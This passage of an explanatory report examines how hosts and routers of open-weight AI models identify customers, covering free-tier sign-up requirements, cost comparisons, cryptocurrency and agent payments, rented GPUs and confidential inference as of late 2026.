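# Know-your-customer checks and anonymous access at hosts of open-weight AI models

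## What is a hosted open-model endpoint, and what does it mean to know its customer?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a text. Anyone with enough hardware can run or change such a model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. The largest open-weight language models need far more hardware than a home computer has, so people who want to use one usually go to a host, a company or network that runs models on its own machines and sells or gives away access to them. The host provides an endpoint, the network address to which the user's software sends its requests.

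In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business identifies a customer, verifies the customer's identity, judges the risk and keeps records. Banks must do this by law. Many hosts of open-weight models ask users little about who they are, and some ask nothing.

The question of who the customer is falls to hosts because a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer decide who may use it or shut a user out, as the maker of a closed model can. Whoever runs a copy decides who may use that copy. The developer can still set licence terms, but a licence is a contract and does not stop a download. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, stresses that these licences are often custom-written, with limits on commercial use or redistribution that ordinary open-source software does not carry. Much of the press still calls these models "open source", and *China's homegrown large models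 power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) explains that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights.

### Why people rent

Home computers don't have enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model alone takes up 500 GB. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimate that inference needs around 20% more memory than the size of the model, which brings the total to 600 GB. They use Nvidia's H100 as a reference, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory that sold for about $25,000 in early 2025. Running the model would take eight of them, at a total price of about $200,000, not including the rest of the server or the electricity.

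The leading open-weight model of December 2026 is nearly three times that size. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same model with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Moonshot serves it in a 4-bit format. In that format, the weights take up 1,400 GB, or 1,680 GB with the extra fifth. That exactly fills 21 H100s, which cost $525,000 at the same price. Long inputs require still more memory, because the machine also has to store intermediate results for all the text it has processed so far.

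Hosted use costs almost nothing by comparison. Hosts charge by the token, a word fragment that averages about three quarters of an English word. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output on Moonshot's own service, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). For a model of the trillion-parameter size, Weights & Biases' *Serverless Inference* page gave a price in September 2026 of $0.71 in and $3.50 out for Kimi K2.7 Code. A few uses, worked out at those prices:

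| Use | Kimi K2.7 Code (1 trillion parameters) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (about 2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| A question of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 | $0.005 | $0.014 |
| An agent's job that reads 1 million tokens and writes 100,000 | $1.06 | $3.00 |
| GPUs to run the model oneself, at 4 bits | about $200,000 | about $525,000 |

The $200,000 would buy about 57 billion tokens of output from Kimi K2.7 Code. Part of the reason for such a large difference is the design of these models. Kimi K2.7 Code is a "mixture of experts", which uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. Each token therefore takes little computing, but all the parameters have to stay in memory in case the next token needs them. This makes the machine wasteful for one person to run alone, but cheap when a thousand people share it.

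Small models can be run without a host. Solaiman and colleagues note that a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. *Open-weight models*, a list of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year or less. A check at a host therefore covers only the capabilities that large open models have and home machines cannot yet run, and that range changes as models improve.

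### How close the open models are

That band matters because open models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, matching the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

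Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Tests of computer hacking bear more directly on misuse than a general index does. On such tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for the open model GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills.

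Open models therefore lag closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the model and the test, with the cyber estimates in the upper part of that range. Both cyber estimates predate Kimi K3.1 Pro and may already be too long. The lag may also be underestimated because, as Raschka points out, the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. For identity checks, the lag matters less than how capable open models are, and that capability rose sharply in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

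### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer wants an open model to explain a piece of code and reaches it through a router, a service that forwards requests from one account to many hosts. The programmer's software sends the router a message containing the question (the prompt), the name of the model and an API key. The key is a secret string that the router issued when the programmer opened the account, and the router uses it to identify whom to bill. The message also carries an IP address, the number identifying the internet connection it came from.

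The router checks the key and picks a host. According to *Provider Routing*, the documentation of a router called OpenRouter, the service compares what each host would actually charge, how fast it answers, and how often it fails or turns requests away. It then picks a host at random for each request, with weights that send most of the traffic to the hosts close to the best. If the request fails, OpenRouter draws again from the rest. A conversation stays with one host as long as that host has the earlier part in its cache. Customers can override all this by naming or excluding hosts, or by requiring hosts that store nothing. A customer who leaves the settings alone does not know in advance which company will receive the prompt, and two unrelated questions sent a minute apart may go to different companies.

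The chosen host splits the prompt into tokens and feeds them to the model, which produces its answer one token at a time. The host sends the answer's tokens to the router, which passes them to the programmer. The router charges the programmer's account, and the host usually charges the router.

This last detail matters for KYC. The host has the prompt, but its paying customer is the router. The account, the key and the payment details are with the router, which stores data about each request, such as the number of tokens and the delay, as OpenRouter discloses in its privacy documentation. The hosts behind it each have their own rules on how long they keep prompts. An investigator who starts from a harmful prompt found at a host would have to go through the router to get any nearer to a person. (OpenRouter also lets customers plug in a key of their own from a particular host, and then the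 host has an account to look at as well.)

### Who the hosts are

Routers are one of several kinds of service, and the kinds differ in who could carry out a check.

| Kind of service | Who owns the machines | What the customer gets | Who holds the customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer or its supplier | The developer's models, ready to use | The developer |
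| Independent inference company | The company or its supplier | Many developers' models, ready to use | The company |
| Router | The hosts behind it | Many hosts through one account | The router |
| Large cloud | The cloud company | Ready models, or bare machines | The cloud company |
| Serverless GPU firm | The firm or its suppliers | A processor by the second, for the customer's own program or model | The firm |
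| Decentralised network | Many separate owners | Ready models or processor time | Depends on the network; there may be no central record |

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly control passes from the first row to the others. Moonshot put the model on its own service on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, listed only Moonshot as a seller on the first day. Moonshot could have refused any user until the weights came out, but after that a refused user could look for another host.

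Solaiman and colleagues make the distinction that matters most here, between managed hosting, where another organisation runs the model, and self-hosting, where the customer runs it on owned or rented machines. A managed host ordinarily receives the prompts as readable text. A company that rents out bare machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) sees only that a customer is using the processor. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Weights & Biases, for instance, sells access to more than thirty ready-to-use models on machines run by the cloud company CoreWeave, but also lets customers upload small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves.

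### What "knowing" a customer involves

KYC consists of several separate duties, and arguments about it often go wrong because one side means all of them and the other means only recording a customer's name. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, has sketched how banking KYC would apply to users of AI systems. A customer might, for example, want a model to search for security holes in a bank's software.

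Identification means asking who the customer is, and verification means checking the answer, for example against an identity document or a photograph. To assess risk, the host asks what the customer wants the model for, looks at the evidence, and works out what would be suspicious for that customer. BlueDot, for example, contrasts a genuine security firm with an unknown entity in North Korea. Monitoring means watching prompts and answers for suspicious patterns. Record-keeping preserves the link between a customer and their use of the model so that somebody can trace an incident afterwards, and reporting means telling the authorities.

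A host can do any of these without most of the others. Weights & Biases keeps records by requiring a team and project name with each request so that it can track usage, but a team name doesn't show who the person is. OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material and may keep flagged content for human review and reporting. This monitoring and reporting works equally well whether or not anyone has checked the customer's name.

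*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the best-known academic proposal, would make companies that rent out computing power act as record keepers and verifiers and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. It builds on the "customer identification program", the written KYC procedure that the US Commerce Department proposed for cloud providers in 2024. But it targets customers who rent enough machines to build or run a frontier system. A footnote excludes services that offer ready-made models, which include most of the endpoints described above, though it adds that the same tools could help regulate them.

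### A ladder of identification

What a host asks of a new user can be anything from nothing to a full investigation. It helps to put the possibilities in order:

1. Nothing. The user needs no account and no key (keyless access), and the host sees an IP address and a prompt.
2. An email address. The host learns that the user can read mail sent there.
3. A phone number. A telephone company stands behind it, and in many countries that company has to register its subscribers.
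4. A payment card. A bank has normally identified the cardholder under its own KYC duties.
5. A government identity document, often with a photograph of the person holding it.
6. A vetted organisation and purpose. The host checks that the organisation exists, that the user belongs to it and that the stated use makes sense.

On rungs two to four, the host collects an identifier and relies on another company to know the person. That may be enough to trace someone after a crime, if the other company keeps good records and is subject to a court that the investigators can reach, but the host itself learns very little at sign-up. The host or a contractor first verifies a legal identity on the fifth rung. The host doesn't learn much about risk until the sixth, since a passport doesn't show what its holder wants from the model. A host can also use tiered access instead of choosing one rung for everybody,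 asking for more as the capability or the risk of the use rises.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and privacy

Critics and defenders of identity checks tend to treat three conditions as one, though each can occur without the other two.

A user is anonymous to the host when the host cannot tell who sent a request. An intermediary can provide this anonymity. For example, the search company DuckDuckGo runs a chat service that removes the user's IP address and other personal metadata before forwarding a prompt, so every request appears to the model's provider to come from DuckDuckGo.

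An account under a pseudonym is a weaker form of knowing the customer, because the host does not know the person's name. But the host can see that the same account sent a series of requests over the past month, and it can close the account. Linking requests in this way is often more useful than a name for spotting a pattern of abuse, provided that the abuser cannot simply open another account.

Whether a host keeps prompts private is a separate question from whether it knows who its customers are. A hospital may sign a contract that identifies it to the host and also requires the host to delete each prompt as soon as it has answered. Another host may let people in without an account but keep everything they type to train future models. Those users may not stay anonymous, because anyone who pastes in a signed letter gives the host a name, even if the host can't trace their IP address.

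## How little do free tiers and ordinary sign-ups ask of a user?

Many hosts let new users query an open-weight model with just an email address. Some offer a free tier, an allowance of requests that renews every day or month. Others give a one-off credit worth a few dollars, and a few require no account. Hosts change these terms often, so those described below apply as of the dates given.

### Intezer's survey and what has changed since

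*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026), published by the security company Intezer on June 3, 2026, surveyed seven hosts and routers with permanent free tiers. Six required only an email address for a working API key. The seventh, the French developer Mistral, required a verified phone number. None asked for a payment method. SambaNova allowed 20 requests a day, Cohere 1,000 calls a month, Cerebras 14,400 requests and about a million tokens a day on most of its free models, and Mistral a billion tokens a month. Fishbein also named two services that required no account, the Berlin gateway Pollinations and DuckDuckGo's chat service.

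Intezer sells security products, and the survey covers free tiers as one of several routes open to an attacker, alongside stolen keys and unprotected servers. Fishbein took the quotas from the hosts' documentation and did not test how hosts respond when someone abuses an account, so the remark that attackers can replace used-up accounts is an untested judgement. The sample comes from public lists that include only providers with a free tier and no card requirement, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all hosts ask for so little.

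Parts of the survey were out of date within six months. Cerebras no longer has a free tier that renews. According to Cerebras' *Rate Limits*, as of November 24, 2026, a new user must add a payment method, which the company verifies, before getting $5 of credit for 30 days and access to the models. In September Cerebras limited the trial to 5 requests a minute, compared with the 30 Fishbein had recorded. Groq, an inference company unrelated to the Grok models, kept its free tier but changed the models on it. The two Llama models for which Fishbein gave quotas no longer appear in Groq's *Rate Limits*, as of November 26. OpenRouter's allowance is the same as in June.

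Access without an account has become scarcer than the advertising suggests. Antseed's *LLM APIs Without an Account* (2026) compares ten services on August 18, and only two of them needed neither an account nor money. One was Pollinations, which still answered anyone on its oldest endpoint but wanted a key on the newer one. The other let an unregistered caller send 30 requests a minute, and 120 in return for an email address. (Antseed sells model access itself and put its own product on the list.)

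### What each class of service asks

The table gives one example per class. For Mistral and Google Cloud, there is only older evidence. Mistral's row comes from Fishbein, and Google Cloud's comes from *Free LLM API resources*, a list of free services for programmers that the pseudonymous cheahjs (2024) last updated on January 28, 2026. The last row, a German university service, comes from NHR@FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation*.

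| Class of service | Example and date | Asked before the first answer | What is free | Models offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless gateway | Pollinations, August 18 | Nothing | Short text answers on the older endpoint | One default model |
| Router | OpenRouter, December 4 | An account, opened with an email address or a Google or GitHub login | 20 requests a minute and 50 a day; 1,000 a day after buying $10 of credit | Nemotron 3 Ultra, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Preview and others |
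| Inference company without a payment check | Groq, November 26 | A verified email address | 1,000 requests and 200,000 tokens a day per language model | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.8 27B |
| Inference company with a payment check | Cerebras, November 24 | A verified payment method | $5 once, for 30 days | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.8 27B |
| Developer's own service | Mistral, June 3 | A verified phone number | A billion tokens a month | Mistral's own models |
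| Large cloud | Google Cloud, January 28 | Strict verification of a payment method | 30 to 60 requests a minute during previews | Three Llama models |
| University service | NHR@FAU, September | Membership of an eligible group or university | Use as capacity allows | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4 Flash and smaller models |

OpenRouter's pages are inconsistent about whether users must pay before they can call a model. Its *Terms of Service*, last updated on August 31, 2026, currently require users to buy at least $5 worth of credits first. According to its page about free models, the free variants need no purchase, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, all new users get a small free allowance. Those two pages are newer and more specific, so they are probably the better guide to what happens in practice.

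Some of the free models are small enough to run at home. By the memory estimate used earlier, Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a good gaming card. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b takes about 72 GB, which fits on one H100. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the three most used free models on OpenRouter, has 550 billion parameters, according to the model list at NHR@FAU, and would need about 330 GB, or five H100s. So a user with an email address can get access to at least one model that hardly anyone could run at home, though it is only a fifth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In January, Groq's free tier included a larger model than Nemotron, Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, at 1,000 requests a day, as cheahjs recorded, but by November Groq's table no longer listed it.

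### What a host learns anyway

A user who gives no name still reveals an IP address and the time of each request. An investigator would need the internet provider's records to link the address to a subscriber. Keyless services use the address to count requests, and Antseed rightly says that keyless access is not the same as anonymous access.

An account also gives the host data about the user's device. The April 2025 version of OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* lists IP address, operating system, browser type and time zone among the data the company may collect automatically. The company may also use session replay, which reconstructs what a visitor did on the site. OpenRouter uses personal data to investigate fraud and abuse, among other things, and gives it to law enforcement when the law requires it or when the company believes in good faith that doing so is necessary, for example to protect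 the public. The clause on device data was still in place in June 2026, when the policy tracker ConductAtlas quoted it. Most of these signals come from the browser, so the host sees them at sign-up and on later visits to the site. A program that sends requests directly to the endpoint reveals much less about the machine it runs on.

OpenRouter logs the time, model and token count of each request, but logs prompts and answers only if the user agrees. From such records, a host could notice an account that works around the clock or sends thousands of requests of nearly the same length. It couldn't tell a spammer from a company translating its catalogue without examining the content. OpenRouter, for example, runs prompts through a model that sorts them by topic, but by default it neither stores the prompts afterward nor ties the results to an account.

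A host that receives requests through a router learns less about the customer. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that when a host requires a user identity, the router sends a hashed one, a code computed from the original that does not reveal it. By default, all requests from one account share one identity. An app with many users can add a pseudonym for each, so that the host can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole app. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement at another router.

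### What a free day is worth

Groq's free tier is easy to price, because the same company also sells the same models. Groq charges paying customers $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million of output for gpt-oss-120b, as of November 24. The free allowance is 200,000 tokens a day:

- If every token were input, the allowance would be worth 0.2 × $0.15 = $0.03 a day.
- If every token were output, it would be worth 0.2 × $0.60 = $0.12.
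- For Qwen3.8 27B, at $0.80 and $4.00 per million, the range is $0.16 to $0.80.

(There is a small doubt about the allowance. Groq labels these figures the base limits of its paid Developer plan, but its price list gives that plan 250,000 tokens a minute, against 8,000 here. cheahjs recorded the same 8,000 for the free tier in January, so these are almost certainly the free limits.)

The per-minute limit restricts users more than the daily total does. A user who sends the maximum of 8,000 tokens a minute uses up the day's allowance in 25 minutes, and a single prompt longer than 8,000 tokens would exceed the limit. An agent job of 1.1 million tokens, like the one priced earlier, would take six days. The allowance is enough for short questions and small scripts, but not for an agent reading a large body of code.

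Opening many free accounts wouldn't save a user much money. A hundred of them would supply at most $12 worth of gpt-oss-120b a day, and few people planning a serious crime would be deterred by having to pay that. So a free tier of this size matters for misuse mainly because it removes the payment record. An investigator who could have traced a card to a bank may be able to trace a free account only to an email address. A host can give tokens away and still keep a payment record, as Cerebras does by requiring a payment method on file for its free trial. But paying doesn't always create a card record, because OpenRouter also accepts cryptocurrency.

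Some allowances are larger. At Groq's rates for gpt-oss-120b, Mistral's billion tokens would be worth $150 to $600 a month, or $5 to $20 a day. That is enough to matter on its own, and Mistral was the only host in Fishbein's survey that asked for a phone number. OpenRouter's free tier is harder to price because it limits requests rather than tokens. Fifty requests, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, would cost about 25 cents at the Kimi K2.7 Code price given earlier. A user who buys $10 of credit gets 1,000 requests a day, which would cost about $5 at the same lengths and price. Requests with longer prompts would be worth more.

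### Why hosts give it away

Free tiers let hosts win customers for a few cents a day, because a programmer who has built something on one company's endpoint has a reason to stay there when the project grows. In a forum answer, *Is there a free tier and what are its limits?*, Groq recommends the free tier for getting started and experimenting, and expects heavier users to upgrade. Groq also shows free users what their requests would have cost on the paid plan. OpenRouter describes its higher free limit as suited to independent developers and early prototypes. A single $10 purchase unlocks that limit for good, even if the balance later falls. OpenRouter writes on its page about free models that it keeps adding to the free supply by signing up more hosts and paying for some of the capacity itself.

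Some hosts offer free access in exchange for users' data. cheahjs noted in January that Mistral's free plan required users to let the company train on their data, and that Google did the same on its AI Studio service outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Other hosts give more credit to users who share more information about themselves, though probably for the sake of sales rather than security. Modal, which rents out GPUs by the second, gave $5 of credit a month at sign-up and $30 once the user had added a payment method. Inference.net gave $1, and $25 to anyone who answered a survey by email.

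A longer sign-up form discourages some potential users. Many people who try a free tier only want to see whether a model can do a particular job, and they can quickly switch to another host. If one host asked for a passport and its competitors didn't, it would lose some of these users to them.

### What hosts do against abuse

The most common control is the rate limit. Groq and Cerebras both say their limits are meant to keep the service stable, share access fairly and protect against misuse, but the limits are much better suited to the first two purposes. They stop a customer from overloading the servers or running a large spam operation for free, but not from asking a single harmful question, which may need only a few hundred tokens.

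A phone check makes each new account harder to open, because a phone number takes more effort to replace than an email address. In January cheahjs listed three services that required one, from Nvidia, Mistral and NLP Cloud.

Hosts also rely on their contracts. OpenRouter's terms forbid users to create a false identity or open several accounts, and require them to be at least 18, which they confirm by accepting the terms. OpenRouter may close any account at any time, for any reason or none. It screens prompts for known malware and child abuse material, and tries to tell the hosts which country a request comes from. It can also demand more information later to confirm that a customer complies with the rules for a particular model. Anyone who wants to do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, needs written approval first, and OpenRouter often answers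 such requests within five business days. Honest safety researchers must therefore have their purpose reviewed, while ordinary users, and dishonest ones who don't disclose their plans, do not.

How well these rules work depends on whether the router can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. OpenRouter says extra accounts or keys won't raise anyone's limits because it governs capacity globally. It doesn't explain how, and may only mean that all users draw on one shared pool. The IP address and device signals give it some chance of recognising a returning user. Hosts behind the router can also help by reporting accounts that abuse their endpoints. But none of these companies publishes how many accounts it closes, or how many of their owners come back.

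As a last resort against abuse, a host can withdraw its free tier. At the top of the list, cheahjs asks users: "Please don't abuse these services, else we might lose them." Cerebras has since ended its free tier, although it doesn't blame abuse.

### A service for known members

NHR@FAU, the high-performance computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, runs open models for researchers and gives priority to groups that sponsor the hardware. Members of Bavarian universities get the remaining capacity. Academics from elsewhere can apply, but the centre decides each case individually and warns them to expect a refusal. Nobody is entitled to an access key, and the centre can revoke one at any time.

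Despite its strict admission rule, the centre never stores questions or answers. It counts the tokens and records the model for each key, so it can trace heavy use to a particular key. A commercial host would find the admission rule hard to copy. A university already knows its staff and students for other reasons, while a host that sells worldwide would have to establish each user's identity from scratch.

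NHR@FAU knows who uses its free service, but on June 11, 2026 it still had to introduce rate limits and access restrictions because people were overloading the models. The centre forbids high-risk applications, though it tells users that it doesn't know their specific plans and can't assess the risk for them.

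## What do cryptocurrency payment, rented GPUs and confidential inference hide from the host?

Paying in cryptocurrency can keep a customer's name from a host, but the host can still read the prompts. A firm that rents out GPUs usually has a record of who is paying but doesn't see what that customer asks the model. Confidential inference, which runs the model inside protected hardware, hides the prompts even when the host supplies the model.

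Stone's *Anonymous LLM Usage With Shielded Payments* lists the parties who might learn something about a request: the payment processor, the machine's operator, the model's provider, the app, and anyone who reads the blockchain. Stone writes for a company that develops private payments, but stresses that hiding a payment does not hide the prompt or the logs.

### Paying by card or in cryptocurrency

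An investigator with a court order can trace a card payment through the bank to the cardholder, though the cardholder is the victim if the card was stolen. Hosts that take cards also have a commercial reason to look for false customers, because a cardholder who reports fraud can have the payment reversed after the host has supplied the tokens.

OpenRouter also accepts USDC, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep each coin worth one dollar. According to OpenRouter's *Crypto API*, customers buy credits with USDC on the website, through a checkout run by the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Customers could once also start these purchases from a program, but OpenRouter removed that function when Coinbase withdrew the software behind it.

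In a Coinbase checkout, the merchant creates a payment page, the customer sends coins from a wallet (software that holds the secret keys for spending them), and Coinbase credits the merchant's account. Coinbase advertises to merchants that buyers can pay with any wallet. As a regulated company, Coinbase has to identify its own account holders, but the person paying OpenRouter doesn't need to be one of them.

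OpenRouter requires people who pay through Coinbase to warrant that the money isn't the proceeds of crime, according to a clause quoted in May 2026 by ConductAtlas' *Cryptocurrency Payment Terms*. But a criminal can make that promise as easily as anyone else. Merchants also face no risk of a cryptocurrency payment being reversed, as Stablecoin Insider notes, which removes the commercial reason for checking who the payer is.

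A cryptocurrency payment on a public blockchain is pseudonymous rather than anonymous. The blockchain is a shared record of every transfer, showing the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. Addresses are strings of characters with no names attached, but the record is permanent and open to everyone, so anyone who connects an address to a person can see all the payments that address has made.

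Suppose a programmer buys $50 of USDC from an exchange that has checked the programmer's passport, moves the coins to a wallet and spends them at a router. The router's records show an investigator which address sent the payment. The blockchain shows that the coins reached that address from the exchange, which has the programmer's passport details. The trail is harder to follow if the coins changed owners many times first, and it may end at an exchange in a country that doesn't cooperate with foreign courts. But anyone can study the wallet's history without a court order, whereas bank statements are private.

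The router also has its own records. OpenRouter's privacy policy of April 2025 covers details of credit purchases as well as the account and device data described earlier. Users can ask OpenRouter to delete their account and data, but the company may keep whatever it needs for legal or business reasons.

### Prepaid tokens and paying agents

An ordinary API key is already a bearer token: the service accepts it from whoever presents it. If a customer gives a key to a friend, the host sees the friend's requests under the customer's account. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* reports that OpenRouter's terms made users responsible in August 2026 for everything done with their keys, unless OpenRouter's own breach caused it.

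A prepaid bearer token is a credential that lets a customer use a host without an account. The customer buys a long random string with a balance attached, and the host deducts the cost of each request from that balance. The host doesn't need a name or an email address, but it can see that the same token paid for a series of requests, and it can cancel the token. Whether anyone can trace the buyer depends on how the buyer paid and what records the seller kept.

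Cryptography can also prevent the seller from linking a purchase to its later use. With a blind signature, the seller signs a token without seeing its serial number and can later confirm that the token is genuine without knowing which customer bought it. Zero-knowledge usage credits also hide which requests came from the same customer.

Software agents can now pay for each request themselves. The best-known method is x402, a protocol named after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", and it doesn't require anyone to open an account with the server first. The agent sends a request, and the server replies with a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent resends the request with the payment attached. The server then checks the payment and answers the request.

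According to Stablecoin Insider, any business that uses Coinbase's merchant service can turn on USDC payments from agents, and an agent can create its own wallet. In an analysis from March, the average x402 payment was around 20 cents, enough for about 14 short questions to Kimi K3.1 Pro at the price given earlier. Someone still has to fund the agent's wallet, so its payments can be traced to whoever did.

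| Method | What the seller of model access sees | Who may know the payer's name |
|---|---|---|
| Card | An account and a card payment | The bank that issued the card |
| USDC through a processor | An account and a payment from a wallet | The exchange that sold the coins |
| Prepaid bearer token | A balance and the requests charged to it | Whoever sold the token |
| Agent paying per request | A wallet address and the requests it paid for | Whoever supplied or funded the wallet |

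### Has Stripe changed what OpenRouter asks?

The payment company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, and Stripe (2026) announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase. In a post about the agreement, OpenRouter (2026) told customers that its product and their integrations would stay the same. It also praised Stripe's management of fraud and abuse, a problem OpenRouter expects to get harder for AI companies.

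Nothing public so far suggests that the sale has changed how OpenRouter identifies users. The only relevant change that ConductAtlas, which tracks the terms of service automatically, recorded between the agreement and mid-September was an increase in the minimum age from 13 to 18. ConductAtlas last captured the terms on October 21, before the sale was completed. But two weeks after completion, OpenRouter was still telling new users to create an account and add credits by card, AliPay or USDC, without mentioning an identity document.

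Stripe already handled OpenRouter's payments in January, according to SiliconANGLE, so it had data on card payers before it owned the company. The larger effect of the acquisition may be to put payment data and usage records in the same group. OpenRouter's 2025 privacy policy lets it share personal data with affiliates. Stripe also handles payments for millions of other businesses, and could use that data to recognise a card or device already involved in fraud elsewhere. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* let it verify the identity of people who use its consumer services, where the law permits. Stripe could therefore tighten checks on card payers without asking everyone for a passport. These checks would be harder to apply to customers who pay in USDC through Coinbase.

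### Running one's own model on a rented GPU

A customer of a serverless GPU firm supplies the program as well as the prompts, and uploads the program in a container, a bundle that includes the other software it needs. When a request comes in, the firm starts the container on an idle GPU. The program loads a model's weights into the GPU's memory, answers the request and waits for more. After a period without requests, the firm shuts the container down and stops charging.

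A customer who rents a GPU can load any open-weight model, including one retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. A managed host, by contrast, offers a fixed list of models and can decline to run one it considers dangerous. The company renting out the GPU could compare the customer's files with a list of known models, but a simple comparison finds only exact copies, and any retraining changes the files.

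The rental firm normally sees the account, the payment, the number of GPUs and how long they ran. It may also see the container's name, the amount of network traffic and whatever the program writes to its log. It doesn't usually see prompts, because these go to the customer's program rather than to a service the firm runs. This privacy depends mostly on contract and habit, since a firm that controls a machine can generally inspect its memory unless the hardware prevents it.

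Sign-up conditions for rented GPUs vary about as much as at managed hosts. According to cheahjs, in January 2026 Google Cloud strictly verified a payment method, while Modal gave new customers $5 of monthly credit without requiring one. Whether GPU rentals legally count as infrastructure as a service (IaaS) depends on the definitions in the rules for cloud providers.

Decentralised markets have no single firm to check customers' identities. On Akash, one of the older ones, a customer publishes a description of the job, owners of machines bid for it, and the winner runs the customer's container. The customer pays from a wallet, and the blockchain records the deal. An investigator can therefore see which address rented which machine, but may find no company with a customer file. Some markets also take cards through a company, which then has ordinary billing records. The machine belongs to a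 stranger, who may be able to see what the customer runs on it.

### When renting is cheaper than paying per token

An H100's $25,000 purchase price comes to 71 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. The rental price must be well above that to cover electricity, the rest of the server, staff and idle time. The calculation below assumes $3 an hour, and all its results are proportional to that figure.

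Kimi K2.7 Code needs eight H100s, which would cost 8 × $3 = $24 an hour to rent. At the per-token price given earlier, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs $0.0049, so renting breaks even at 24 ÷ 0.0049, or about 4,900 questions an hour. For the agent job priced earlier, renting breaks even at 24 ÷ 1.06, or about 23 jobs an hour.

The table applies the same method to two other models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 21 H100s, but servers usually hold eight, so the table uses 24. The comparison for gpt-oss-120b uses Groq's prices.

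| Model | H100s | Rent per hour | Questions per hour to break even | Agent jobs per hour to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | $3 | 3,300 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8 | $24 | 4,900 | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 | $72 | 5,100 | 24 |

A company with thousands of users could reach these volumes if its servers were tuned well enough to keep up, but one person could not. Someone who asked Kimi K2.7 Code 200 questions in an eight-hour day would pay about $1 at a host that charges by the token, compared with $192 to rent the machines.

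The program has to reload the model after every shutdown, which reduces the savings from billing by the second. If the weights load at 2 GB a second, the 500 GB of Kimi K2.7 Code take a little over four minutes. At $24 an hour, that costs $1.67, about the price of 340 questions at a managed host.

A single user who rents GPUs to run a very large model probably has a reason other than saving money. There are many honest reasons, such as keeping a hospital's records confidential or running a researcher's own version of a model. But anyone else who wants an altered model and private prompts has the same options at the same price. An extra $190 a day would deter someone who was merely curious, but probably not a criminal group that expected to earn thousands.

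Smaller models are much cheaper to run on rented GPUs. At the assumed rate, Modal's $5 credit would pay for 100 minutes on one H100, enough for a session with an altered version of gpt-oss-120b. On eight H100s, the credit would last only 12.5 minutes, and loading Kimi K2.7 Code would take a third of that time.

### How confidential inference works

Many hosts promise not to keep prompts. OpenRouter sorts endpoints by what they promise. Some store nothing routinely, except for child sexual abuse material, some may keep prompts only to prevent abuse, and some may keep prompts and train on them. Users have to trust hosts to keep these promises, and even a host that stores nothing can read a prompt while the model processes it.

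Confidential inference replaces part of that trust with hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a machine that even the machine's owner can't normally look into. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all make chips with this feature. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a typical arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. The host publishes the source code of the program that will handle prompts. Anyone can build the program from that code and compute its fingerprint, a short number that changes if the program changes.
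2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes the fingerprint of the program that is actually running. It signs a certificate containing that fingerprint, using a key that the chip's maker can vouch for. This certificate is called an attestation.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, the software encrypts the prompt with a key that only the protected machine can use. A router or app in between can pass the prompt on but can't read it.
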